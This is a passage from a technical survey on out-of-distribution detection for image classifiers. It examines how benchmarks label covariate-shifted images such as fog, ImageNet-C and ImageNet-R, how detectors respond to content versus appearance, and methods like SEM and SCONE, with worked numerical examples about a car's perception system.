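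The csID images come from three datasets. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs, with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet images.

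The 1,000-class benchmark has 95,000 ID images, of which 45,000 are clean and almost a third are from ImageNet-R. Fog is one of the 15 corruptions, so only about 670 images, or 0.7%, are foggy. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles weather, because a detector could reject every foggy image and hardly lower its score.

"Near" and "far" also have a different meaning here, based on how hard the datasets are for detectors. Zhang and colleagues found the ImageNet classes too varied to group by meaning, so they put the harder datasets in the near-OOD group and the easier ones in the far-OOD group. Detectors' worse performance on the near-OOD images therefore follows from how the groups were defined.

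The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points when the test included the csID images. For maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The formula above gives this detector an AUROC of about 47% for the csID images alone, slightly worse than guessing. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

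Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why an ideal detector would accept csID images. The first is that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a changed picture of a dog unknown. The second, which other defenders of the class rule also give, is that rejecting csID images discards useful answers from a classifier that generalizes to them.

The argument about wasted answers applies only to images that the classifier gets right. The standard network, a ResNet-50, was 76.18% accurate on clean images and 54.35% accurate on all ID images together, which implies about 35% accuracy on the csID images. It therefore misclassified nearly two thirds of the csID images. Rejecting those images would have prevented errors, yet the benchmark counts each such rejection as a mistake. The comparison with a human annotator still holds, but it is about what the image shows and gives no reason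 to trust the network's output.

Their formal definition does not settle the matter either. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where a reference distribution has almost none. If the reference is a set of clear-day images, images of pedestrians in heavy fog may well meet this definition, because the set contains almost nothing like them. Zhang and colleagues keep such images in-distribution by separately deciding to count an image as ID whenever its correct label is on the classifier's list.

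### Shifted images in both the known and the unknown classes

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) object in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* that full-spectrum benchmarks add shifted images only to the known classes. In OpenOOD v1.5, every painting from ImageNet-R is in-distribution, so a detector could raise its score by accepting anything that looks like a painting.

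Their benchmark ImageNet-FS-X largely removes this clue. They split ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, separating close relatives where possible. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog, is unknown. They then split ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 by the same list. About half the images in each group have a changed appearance (25,135 of 50,135 ID images and 24,865 of 49,865 OOD images), so knowing that an image is a painting no longer helps much in telling whether it is ID or OOD.

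They tested nine detectors that use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Adding shifted images to the benchmark lowered every detector's AUROC, by between 3.7 and 7.3 points. The best detector, NegPrompt, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%. These drops are smaller than in OpenOOD v1.5, but this does not show that CLIP detectors tolerate shift better, because the models, the classes and the OOD images all differ. The detectors' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. A developer choosing among them without the shifted images would have made much the same choice, but would have overestimated the chosen detector's performance.

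A companion benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses natural shifts. Its wildlife photographs come from automatic cameras at new locations, and its satellite images come from different years. On the satellite images, all nine detectors had an AUROC between 51% and 57%, which is close to guessing. Noda and colleagues labelled wildlife photographs with no animal as OOD. A biologist who wants alerts only for unfamiliar species would consider every alert for an empty photograph a false alarm, so the wildlife scores do not measure how well a detector would work for that purpose.

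*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) proposes RAS, which adjusts a network's hidden activations to match a typical ID profile before computing the energy score. It reports full-spectrum results on the OpenOOD benchmarks for RAS and about 20 other methods. On ImageNet, averaged over five OOD datasets, ASH had the highest AUROC, at 76.25%. ASH is a 2023 method that removes most of the activations and simplifies the rest. RAS had 70.25%, the maximum softmax probability 67.71% and the plain energy score 66.67%. In the standard setting, without csID images, RAS had 86.55% and the energy score 84.03%.

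ASH, the method with the best average, had an AUROC of 89.53% on textures but only 54.66% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset of 980 other ImageNet categories. No method in the comparison exceeded 61.33% on SSB-hard.

### One detector under four sets of labels

A detector's score can change a great deal when only the labels change. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 clean images of known classes, 1,000 foggy images of known classes and 1,000 images of novel classes. The detector flags 50 of the clean images, 600 of the foggy ones and 900 of the novel ones.

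Suppose also that the model's output is wrong for 40 clean images, 250 foggy ones and all 1,000 novel ones. The detector flags 20 of the errors on clean images, 220 on foggy ones and 900 on novel ones. The table shows the detector's scores under four ways of counting. Detection is the share of the images it should flag that it flags, and false alarms are the share of the others that it flags.

| Treatment of the foggy images | Detection | False alarms |
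|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Counted as ID | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 650 of 2,000 = 32.5% |
| Counted as OOD | 1,500 of 2,000 = 75% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| All images scored by model error | 1,140 of 1,290 = 88.4% | 410 of 1,710 = 24.0% |

A supplier who leaves fog out of the benchmark can truthfully advertise 90% detection and 5% false alarms, but an operator in a foggy region will find that the system flags 60% of foggy images. If fog is counted as OOD, the false alarm rate stays at 5%, but the detector looks worse at finding novel objects even though it still flags 900 of the 1,000.

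Scoring by model error, which Guérin and colleagues argue for, splits the 600 flagged foggy images into 220 where the system was right to withhold a wrong output and 380 where it withheld a correct one. The other three rows don't show this difference.

### How to label the images

*Record the condition and its severity separately from the class.* If the test set holds only the labels "ID" and "OOD", nobody can rescore the detector under another rule without labelling the images again. A fuller record for the car might look like this:

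| Object | Condition | Can people name the object from this image? | Model's output | Class rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Clear | Yes | Right | ID | ID |
| Pedestrian | Fog, visibility 150 m | Yes | Wrong | ID | OOD |
| Kangaroo | Fog, visibility 150 m | Yes | Wrong | OOD | OOD |
| Pedestrian | Fog, visibility 20 m | No | Wrong | Separate group | OOD |

The condition matters because, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, risks and remedies differ even between shifts of the same type. A developer might deal with sensor noise by cleaning up the image, but that would do little for glare. The severity matters because an average over all levels can hide the point at which the system stops working. If half of the 1,000 foggy images show light fog and half show dense fog, the 600 flags could be 120 in light fog (24%) and 480 in dense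 fog (96%), and an operator might find both rates acceptable.

Checking the class of every image also reveals known classes in the OOD group. Tiny ImageNet, for example, contains dogs, and a CIFAR-10 detector was scored as correct when it rejected them. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR classes, and 1,305 from Places365 for a similar reason.

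*Images too degraded to keep their label belong in a separate group.* When a tester adds artificial fog to a photograph, the easiest way to label the result is to copy the original label. The image is then labelled "pedestrian" even if the fog completely hides the person. Under the class rule, a detector loses a point for flagging this image, while a network that happens to guess "pedestrian" gets credit. The tester should ask people who have not seen the original to name the object. If they can't, the image should go in the separate group, where the right response is to flag it.

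In the worked example, suppose people cannot name the object in 200 of the 1,000 foggy images, and the detector flags 190 of those. Those 190 flags are correct, so the false-alarm rate is calculated on the other 800 foggy images and falls from 60% to 51% (410 of 800). Deleting the 200 images would give the same 51%, but it would not show whether the detector flags fog that makes the camera useless.

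A benchmark should state whether it counts images with a covariate shift as ID or OOD before reporting scores, because researchers still use opposite rules. *COOkeD* (2025) treats these images as ID because the classifier should be able to classify them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores detectors on how well they detect covariate shifts, because such shifts can make a network's output unreliable. Zhang and colleagues criticize PyTorch-OOD, a software library for testing detectors, for a set-up that favours flagging images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Without a stated rule, a reader may take a detector's sensitivity to blur for a strength when the application needs a detector that tolerates blur.

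The tester should also say which class is positive. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats ID images as positive and OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 values are not directly comparable.

A benchmark should report results for each group separately, because overall figures can combine different problems. In the example, the overall detection rate is 88.4% and the false alarm rate is 24.0%. In fog, the detector catches 88% of the model's errors but also flags 51% of the model's correct outputs. On clean images, it flags only 3% of correct outputs but misses half of the errors. An engineer needs to make the detector less sensitive to fog and more sensitive to ordinary mistakes, but could not tell this from the overall figures.

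Each csID dataset also needs its own figure. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) measured how well existing detectors distinguish shifted images from ordinary ImageNet images. For mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2, most had an AUROC between 54% and 59%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For stronger shifts, some reached 85% to 87%. Under the class rule, detectors with these scores would raise few extra false alarms on ImageNet-V2 but many on the strongly shifted images. If a tester pools the two, adding more ImageNet-V2 images makes the detector look more tolerant of shift than it is.

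A benchmark should fix the mix of clean and shifted images, because the mix can strongly affect the scores. In the full-spectrum tables of Guglielmo and Masana, adding csID images to the test lowered the average AUROC of the energy score by 17.4 points on ImageNet, from 84.03% to 66.67%, and by 28.6 points on the 200-class subset, from 87.51% to 58.96%. The mix may explain part of this difference, so the larger drop does not by itself show that the network trained on 200 classes copes much worse with shifted images.

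However, about 79% of the ID images in the smaller benchmark are shifted, compared with 53% in the larger one. ImageNet-R covers only the smaller benchmark's 200 classes, so all 30,000 of its images remain there, while the numbers of clean images and of images from the other csID datasets shrink to about a fifth. Applying the earlier formula to each benchmark gives an AUROC of about 51% for the csID images. The different mix can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two drops.

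A tester should therefore publish the number of images in each group and weight the groups in any overall score by how often each condition is likely to occur in use. If 5% of a car's images of known classes are foggy, the example detector's false-alarm rate under the class rule is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%, compared with 32.5% when half are foggy. If the report gives the separate rates, someone in a foggier place can recalculate the overall rate.

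*The unknown classes should undergo the same shift as the known ones.* A car may meet an unknown object, such as a kangaroo, in the same fog as a pedestrian. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests this case with a stream of known and unknown classes under the same changing conditions. Some existing methods, which rely on information about the training distribution, dropped to an AUROC of around 50%, meaning they could no longer tell known from unknown classes.

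All the novel images in the worked example are clear, so the tester cannot tell from the original 3,000 images whether the detector distinguishes new objects from known ones in fog. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 foggy images of novel classes. The detector already flags 600 of the foggy images of known classes. If it flags 620 of the added images, it is responding almost entirely to the weather in fog, and its 90% detection rate holds only on clear days. If it flags 990, it still distinguishes new objects from known ones in fog, and a higher threshold for rejection might remove many of the false alarms.

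*A benchmark should label regions and objects as well as whole images.* The benchmarks above give each image a single label, and Zhang and colleagues left object detection and the labelling of individual pixels to a later version. A driving scene rarely fits a single label. If a kangaroo stands at the roadside among cars and pedestrians, calling the whole image OOD gives a detector full credit for an alarm that does not locate the problem, and no credit for identifying the cars correctly. Calling the image ID because most of its pixels show known classes is worse, since it penalises the detector for flagging the kangaroo.

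For such scenes, the tester should record the class and condition of each region, including regions that nobody can identify, such as the far end of a foggy street. Even with these labels, counting only pixels is misleading because nearby objects fill much more of the picture. If one kangaroo covers 20,000 pixels and a more distant one covers 200, a detector that finds only the nearer animal detects 99% of the novel pixels but half of the kangaroos.

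## Testing whether a detector reacts to content or appearance

A detector can score well on unknown classes by responding to differences in how people collected the images, as Ahmed and Courville warned, rather than to what the images contain. Suppose a tester collects kangaroo photographs in a sunny country and street photographs in a cloudy one. A detector that responds only to bright light will separate the two sets almost perfectly. On the road, it will miss kangaroos in cloudy weather and raise false alarms in sunny weather.

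A detector that reacts only to appearance is useless for finding new objects, but it may serve as a weather alarm.

Wang and colleagues place semantic and covariate shift on separate axes, and a test image can differ from the training images along either or both. In their example, a car's perception system has learned to recognize cars by day. It needs a semantic shift detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, and a covariate shift detector to flag night driving, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop. They would prefer a classifier that stays accurate at night, but they ask for the second detector because real classifiers become less accurate there.

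### New classes that look familiar

To measure how a detector reacts to content alone, a tester needs images of new classes that otherwise resemble the training images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a set, ImageNet-OOD, for networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains those classes, because its creators collected all its images by the same procedure.

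A shared source does not guarantee that the classes are new, so they removed several groups of doubtful ones:

- Broader and narrower versions of known classes had to go. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is a known class.
- They dropped all living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy is inconsistent there. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not recorded as a parent of "cattle".
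- They also dropped classes that a coarser reading of the classifier would cover. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and a cat is then arguably a known class with an unusual look.

They spent another 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which excludes pairs such as viola and violin. They also spent six hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animal classes, so it can't show directly how a detector would respond to a kangaroo.

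They compared these new classes with the paintings and cartoons of known classes in ImageNet-R. Because the comparison would be unfair if the paintings were further from the training images, they measured how far each test image lies from its closest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other pictures. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups of similar distance and calculated the AUROC of each group against ordinary ImageNet images.

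More distant groups were easier to detect, as expected. At the same distance, however, three newer detectors (Energy, ReAct and ViM) detected ImageNet-R more easily than the new classes, and the difference was statistically significant for each detector. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features stray from the usual directions of variation.

The next table gives AUROC values averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an older dataset of new classes, drawn from a different source. In every column, the detector should give the known classes the higher in-distribution score.

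| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes come from the same source as the known ones, it is 0.3 points worse. Much of the gain on OpenImage-O most likely came from differences between the sources. In the last column, ViM rates a painting or cartoon of a known class as more familiar than a photograph of a new class in only 36 of 100 pairs, and in the other 64 it rates the photograph as more familiar.

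The newer detectors react more strongly to style than the maximum softmax probability does, but they are worse at picking out the images that the network gets wrong. Networks misclassify many ImageNet-R images, which could be a reason to flag them, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested how well the same detectors catch errors. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD together, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 67.1% for ViM and 66.4% for Energy.

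A modest change to an image can move it far down a detector's ranking. In one example, a network recognized an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all the detectors compared ranked the picture above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, and the maximum softmax probability still ranked the picture above 95.3% of those images. But the Energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This is a single photograph, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

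Some of the sensitivity to appearance does not come from training. The researchers ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks had no training images, so the detectors had no basis for separating familiar images from new ones, and the AUROC should have been about 50%. It was for the new classes, but the detectors confidently rated strongly blurred images as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as in-distribution.

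Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their benchmark tests semantic shift with unseen ImageNet categories and unseen species or models of birds, cars and aircraft, graded as easy or hard by their similarity to the known ones. It tests covariate shift with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and Waterbirds, which pastes known birds onto new backgrounds. With a ResNet-50, the Energy score had an AUROC of 87.04% on ImageNet-R, 79.76% on the easy unseen ImageNet categories and 74.96% on the hard ones. Energy beat the maximum softmax probability by an average of 2.5 points on the covariate tests, but the two were nearly equal on the semantic tests, at 80.65% and 80.68%.

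They also found that a detector can learn the look of particular outliers. Outlier Exposure trains a network to give equal probability to every class on a collection of unrelated images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it reached an average AUROC of nearly 99%, but the training outliers resembled the test outliers. When the training outliers were scene photographs, it did worse than ordinary training on most ImageNet-scale tests. Its AUROC on the harder unseen bird species was 73.83%, compared with 79.33% for ordinary training. A developer who trains a detector on outliers should therefore test it on outliers from another source.

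### Grading content and appearance separately

The tests above sort images into known and new classes, but a new class can closely resemble a known one or have nothing in common with it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* places each test image on a grid with eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift.

The method uses CLIP, which represents images and their descriptions in the same feature space. The researchers combined class names with style descriptions, changed either the class or the style, and learned a rotation of the feature space that puts content in one half of the features and appearance in the other. They then applied the same rotation to images. In each half, the distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet image determines the level.

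The separation is good but incomplete. The content half alone classified 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.1% for all the features. The appearance half alone classified 7.3% correctly, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

On 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images, each extra level of semantic shift raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 5.59 points, or nearly 40 points from the first level to the eighth. At that rate, the same detector would score 28 points higher on a benchmark of level 7 images than on one of level 2 images, although both benchmarks would label all their images "OOD". GradNorm and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features, gained only about one point per level, so they seem to rely on something other than content.

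Each extra level of covariate shift lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 1.95 points, so new content was slightly harder to detect when the image also looked unfamiliar. If the same holds for driving images, a detector is less likely to flag a kangaroo in haze than in clear air.

Here content matters more than appearance, which seems to contradict the ImageNet-OOD results. The range of styles probably explains much of the difference. ImageNet-21K has few images with drastic style changes, and only 63 of its 11.6 million images combine the lowest level of semantic shift with one of the three highest levels of covariate shift. The grid of real images therefore barely tests detectors on familiar content that looks very strange, which is what ImageNet-R contains.

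To fill this gap, the researchers generated images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass, with 5,000 images in each cell of the grid. For five of the eight detectors, a stranger style now made an image easier to detect. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.91 points per level of covariate shift and 2.71 per level of semantic shift, so it reacted to style at least as strongly as to content. The maximum softmax probability gained only 0.23 points per level of covariate shift. These figures are less certain than those for photographs because detectors can also react to traces left by the image generator.

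### Why the same scores make poor weather alarms

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, from May 2026, tested whether detectors notice changes in appearance when they are meant to flag them. Most were post-hoc detectors, which calculate a score from a trained network without retraining it. The table shows some of the AUROC values for telling changed images of ImageNet classes from ordinary ones. GenImage contains pictures made by image generators.

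| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.5% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 75.8% | 81.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 58.6% | 59.4% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| ViM | 57.9% | 56.0% | 76.3% | 87.1% |
| DiffPath (diffusion model) | 62.4% | 52.6% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 90.6% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 72.0% |

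On ImageNet-V2 and GenImage, where the shifts are slight, the post-hoc detectors performed close to chance. On corrupted images, most scored between about 74% and 76%. In roughly one out of four pairs of clean and corrupted images, the detector rated the corrupted image as more normal. These averages show that a developer cannot assume a detector built for new classes will also work for flagging weather changes, although they do not give a separate figure for fog.

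The layers these detectors use may be part of the cause. In the transformer tested, features from the middle layers best separated shifted images from ordinary ones. The last layers concentrate on the class and may discard small changes in appearance. Wang and colleagues found that, in a network trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of the remaining classes produced nearly normal activations in the early layers and unusual ones only later. Photographs of house numbers already produced unusual activations in the early layers. A weather alarm may therefore work better on middle layers, and a detector of new objects on late ones.

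Examples of the shift help a detector a great deal. S-PUNA, the method proposed in the May 2026 paper, takes a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. It labels the mixed images furthest from the ordinary set as shifted, spreads the labels step by step to their neighbours, and trains a classifier on the labelled images. S-PUNA reached an average AUROC of 97.89% on slight shifts and 98.51% on large ones.

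S-PUNA performed much worse on shifts that were not in its training data. After training on ImageNet-C, it scored 62.79% on ImageNet-V2 and 56.80% on GenImage. A developer with unlabelled footage that includes fog could use such a method to build a fog alarm, but should not expect the alarm to detect mud on the lens.

Even a perfect weather detector would flag foggy images that the network classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues propose a measure called *outlier-aware accuracy* to account for this. An accepted image counts as a success if the network classifies it correctly, and a rejected image counts if it comes from the shifted set and the network would have misclassified it. The measure is the share of successes among all images. Averaged over thresholds, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.661 and Energy 0.655. This difference is tiny, but it reverses their order on detecting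 covariate shift, where Energy ranked higher.

The detector from the earlier labelling example also illustrates a drawback of this measure. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 foggy images of known classes, it accepts 1,300 correct outputs and rejects 220 wrong outputs in fog, giving an outlier-aware accuracy of 76%. Switching the detector off would raise this to 85.5%, because the network is right on 1,710 of the 2,000 images.

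Outlier-aware accuracy counts rejecting a correct output as equal to accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong output is 99 times as harmful, the detector reduces the total loss by about four fifths, from 28,710 to 5,360 units. An operator should therefore weight each kind of error by its real consequences before deciding that a detector does more harm than good.

### Methods that look only for changes of appearance

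Some researchers have tried to build a score that responds to appearance but not to content. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into coarse and fine parts. Blurring the image slightly gives the coarse part, which holds the main shapes. Subtracting the coarse part from the original leaves the fine part, which holds edges, texture and noise.

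The CovariateFlow method learns what fine detail normally goes with a given coarse picture. It uses a normalizing flow, a generative network built from reversible steps, so it can calculate an exact probability density. The network trains only on ordinary images and needs no class labels. A noisy sensor gives an image more fine detail than is normal for its coarse part, while an out-of-focus lens gives it less.

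Density alone gives misleading results, because the network tends to rate a blurred image as very probable. Viviers and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the size of the gradient of the log density with respect to the image, which catches blur and colour changes but misses noise. If L is the log density and G the size of the gradient, the score is

|L − mean of L| / (standard deviation of L) + |G − mean of G| / (standard deviation of G)

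with the means and standard deviations taken from the training images. For example, if a blurred image has an L three standard deviations above the mean and a G two below it, the score is 5. A detector that looked only for low densities would have accepted the image.

On 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes, the combined score's AUROC averaged 72.3%, rising from 64.2% at the mildest level of corruption to 80.0% at the most severe. Density alone averaged 25.5% and the gradient alone 61.8%. On CIFAR-10, the combined score averaged 74.9%. It beat the other generative methods in the study, but these averages are still modest for an alarm, and the images are much smaller than those from a car camera.

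Fine and coarse detail also correspond only loosely to appearance and content. Viviers and colleagues use a formal definition in which covariate shift leaves the distribution of coarse detail unchanged. But dusk and fog change brightness and contrast across the whole scene, so they alter coarse detail too. A new object may also have an unfamiliar texture, which changes the fine detail. The study mostly tests corrupted images of known classes, so it does not show that the score would ignore a new object, such as a kangaroo, on a clear day.

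Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass through the network for every image, which takes time and memory. The score also rises with severity at different rates for different corruptions, so mild noise may reach a given threshold while blur reaches it only when severe.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, can also be used to detect shifts. One method adds noise to the test image, uses a model trained on ordinary images to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Viviers and colleagues found that this worked well for noise and blur but poorly for colour changes. DiffPath instead scores an image by the path it follows as a diffusion model moves it towards pure noise. In the table above, DiffPath does no better than the post-hoc detectors on corrupted images and is close to chance on generated ones. Those figures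 also only compare shifted images with ordinary ones. To show that a method separates changes in content from changes in appearance, it would also need to be tested on new classes with a familiar look.

### A two-way test

A developer can find out what a detector reacts to by changing one thing at a time. They first fix the threshold that the system will use, such as the one at which the detector flags 5% of ordinary images. Changing the threshold between conditions would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

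The first half of the test keeps the content fixed and varies the appearance. The tester takes scenes with known objects and adds fog in steps, then does the same for darkness, blur and any other condition that matters. Each condition needs its own curve of detector score against severity, because the scores can rise at different rates. Real recordings of the same places in fog are a useful check, since a detector may respond to traces of the software that added the artificial fog.

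The second half of the test keeps the appearance fixed and varies the content. The tester records unfamiliar objects with the same camera, in the same places and at the same levels of fog. These objects range from close relatives of the known classes to things that have nothing in common with them. Leaving a class out of training takes less work, but it tests a retrained network instead of the one the developer will deploy.

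The tester then plots the share of images flagged at each severity level, with one curve for known objects and one for new objects, and adds the network's error rate on the known objects. The numbers below are invented.

| Visibility | Known objects flagged | New objects flagged | Network wrong on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 70% | 4% |
| 300 m | 12% | 71% | 6% |
| 150 m | 45% | 78% | 12% |
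| 60 m | 90% | 93% | 55% |

In clear air, the detector flags new objects 65 percentage points more often than known ones, so it is responding to content. In fog with 60 m visibility, the gap is 3 points, and nearly all its alarms are responses to the fog. An operator who must stop the car at that visibility might accept this, but someone who needs to find unfamiliar objects in fog could not use the detector.

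At 150 m, the detector flags 45% of the images of known objects, although the network gets only 12% wrong. Flagging therefore discards a correct output for at least 33% of the images.

The tester should count separate scenes rather than frames, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. With 200 independent scenes at each step, a flag rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish it reliably from 40%.

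## Making the system handle weather, lighting and sensor changes

A developer who wants a car to keep working in fog can improve the network so that it labels more foggy images correctly, or change the detector so that it flags fewer of them. These aims are easy to confuse because a benchmark built on the class rule counts a detector as correct when it accepts an image of a pedestrian in fog, even if the network doesn't recognize the pedestrian.

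### An accurate network and a quiet detector

The detector from the labelling example flags 600 of 1,000 foggy images of known classes, including 220 of the 250 that the network gets wrong. If the developer makes the detector ignore fog but doesn't change the network, the detector flags only 50 of these images, including 25 that the network gets wrong. If the developer also trains the network on fog, the network gets only 40 images wrong, and the detector again flags 50 images, including 20 of those 40.

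| Per 1,000 foggy images of known classes | Original system | Quiet detector, same network | Quiet detector, better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 600 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 225 | 20 |
| Right outputs withheld | 380 | 25 | 30 |
| Loss, if a wrong output costs 99 and a withheld one costs 1 | 3,350 | 22,300 | 2,010 |

Under the class rule, the false-alarm rate in fog falls from 60% to 5% in both new versions, so the benchmark gives them the same score. But with the old network, the car now acts on 225 wrong outputs instead of 30.

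The two-way test would show the difference because it measures how often the network is right on known objects, how often the detector flags known objects, and how often it flags new ones. Papers on handling shift usually report only one or two of these figures.

### Subtracting style from the score

The SEM score from *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* aims only at a quiet detector. It assumes that an image's features x consist of a content part x_s and a style part x_n, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Dividing by p(x_n) and taking logarithms gives

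SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

The method estimates p(x) from the network's last features because they mix content and style. It estimates p(x_n) from the first layer, using the same averages and standard deviations that scored almost perfectly on the old version of DIGITS. For each probability, it fits a mixture of bell curves to the training images.

Invented values for the digit benchmark show how the subtraction works:

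| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Photographed house number | −60 | −42 | −18 |
| Letter in the style of the training digits | −45 | −6 | −39 |

A detector that used log p(x) alone would reject the house number before the letter. After the subtraction, a threshold of −25 accepts both digits and rejects the letter.

The table below gives AUROC values from the paper's three benchmarks, with the shifted images of known classes counted as in-distribution.

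| Benchmark | Unknown classes | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis score | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | Near-OOD | 36.1% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| DIGITS | Far-OOD | 54.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| OBJECTS | Near-OOD | 71.6% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| OBJECTS | Far-OOD | 72.3% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| COVID | Near-OOD | 21.7% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| COVID | Far-OOD | 29.7% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM gains most on near-OOD images in DIGITS and COVID. In DIGITS, log p(x) alone already gave a near-OOD AUROC of 87.28%, and subtracting the style term added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement over older detectors came from a better model of the last features. On far-OOD images, the subtraction added 8.9 points, though the AUROC without it was low.

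SEM is weak on some images that should be easy to reject. In COVID, its AUROC for telling everyday photographs from chest X-rays was 52.5%, close to guessing, while the Mahalanobis score reached 77.1%. When the test left out the shifted digits, SEM scored 77.3% on textures, compared with 99.3% for the maximum softmax probability. This is probably because a strange style makes log p(x_n) very low, and SEM subtracts that term, which raises the score. On a road, the same effect could make SEM accept images from a failing camera.

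The assumption that content and style are independent fails whenever some objects appear mostly in certain conditions. In general, p(x)/p(x_n) is the probability of the content *given* the style. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images show snow. Ten of these show snowploughs, ten show cars, and no other image shows a snowplough. A snowplough in snow gets a ratio of (10/1,000)/(20/1,000) = 0.5, although only 1% of the training images show one. A snowplough on a dry road gets a ratio of zero, or close to zero after the method smooths the probabilities.

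A pedestrian in snow also gets a score of zero, because none of the snowy training images shows a pedestrian. SEM flags the combination even though the network can recognize pedestrians and was trained on snowy images. The score is meant to prevent this kind of alarm.

The paper does not report classification accuracy for the shifted images, so it is unclear from the results whether the outputs SEM accepts are right or, like those the quiet detector accepted with the old network, mostly wrong.

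### Learning from unlabelled images collected in use

A car fleet records large amounts of unlabelled footage, some of which shows fog or unknown objects. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses such footage to improve the classifier and the detector together. It treats the footage as an unsorted mixture of ordinary images, shifted images of known classes and images of unknown classes.

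Their method, SCONE, uses the energy score, which is calculated from the network's logits f₁ to f_K:

E(x) = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K)

The energy is low when at least one class has a high logit. The detector accepts images with negative energy and rejects the rest.

SCONE builds on WOODS, a 2022 method that trains the network to give positive energy to as many unlabelled images as possible. To stop the network from rejecting everything, WOODS requires it to give negative energy to nearly all labelled training images and to keep classifying them accurately. This works if the unlabelled images are either ordinary or unknown. If they include foggy pedestrians, training pushes those towards rejection too, which flattens their class probabilities and causes wrong labels.

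SCONE's only change is to require the labelled images to have energy below a margin η, such as −10, instead of below zero. An image of a pedestrian in fog usually has features close to those of a clear image, so pushing the clear image's energy far below zero also lowers the foggy image's energy.

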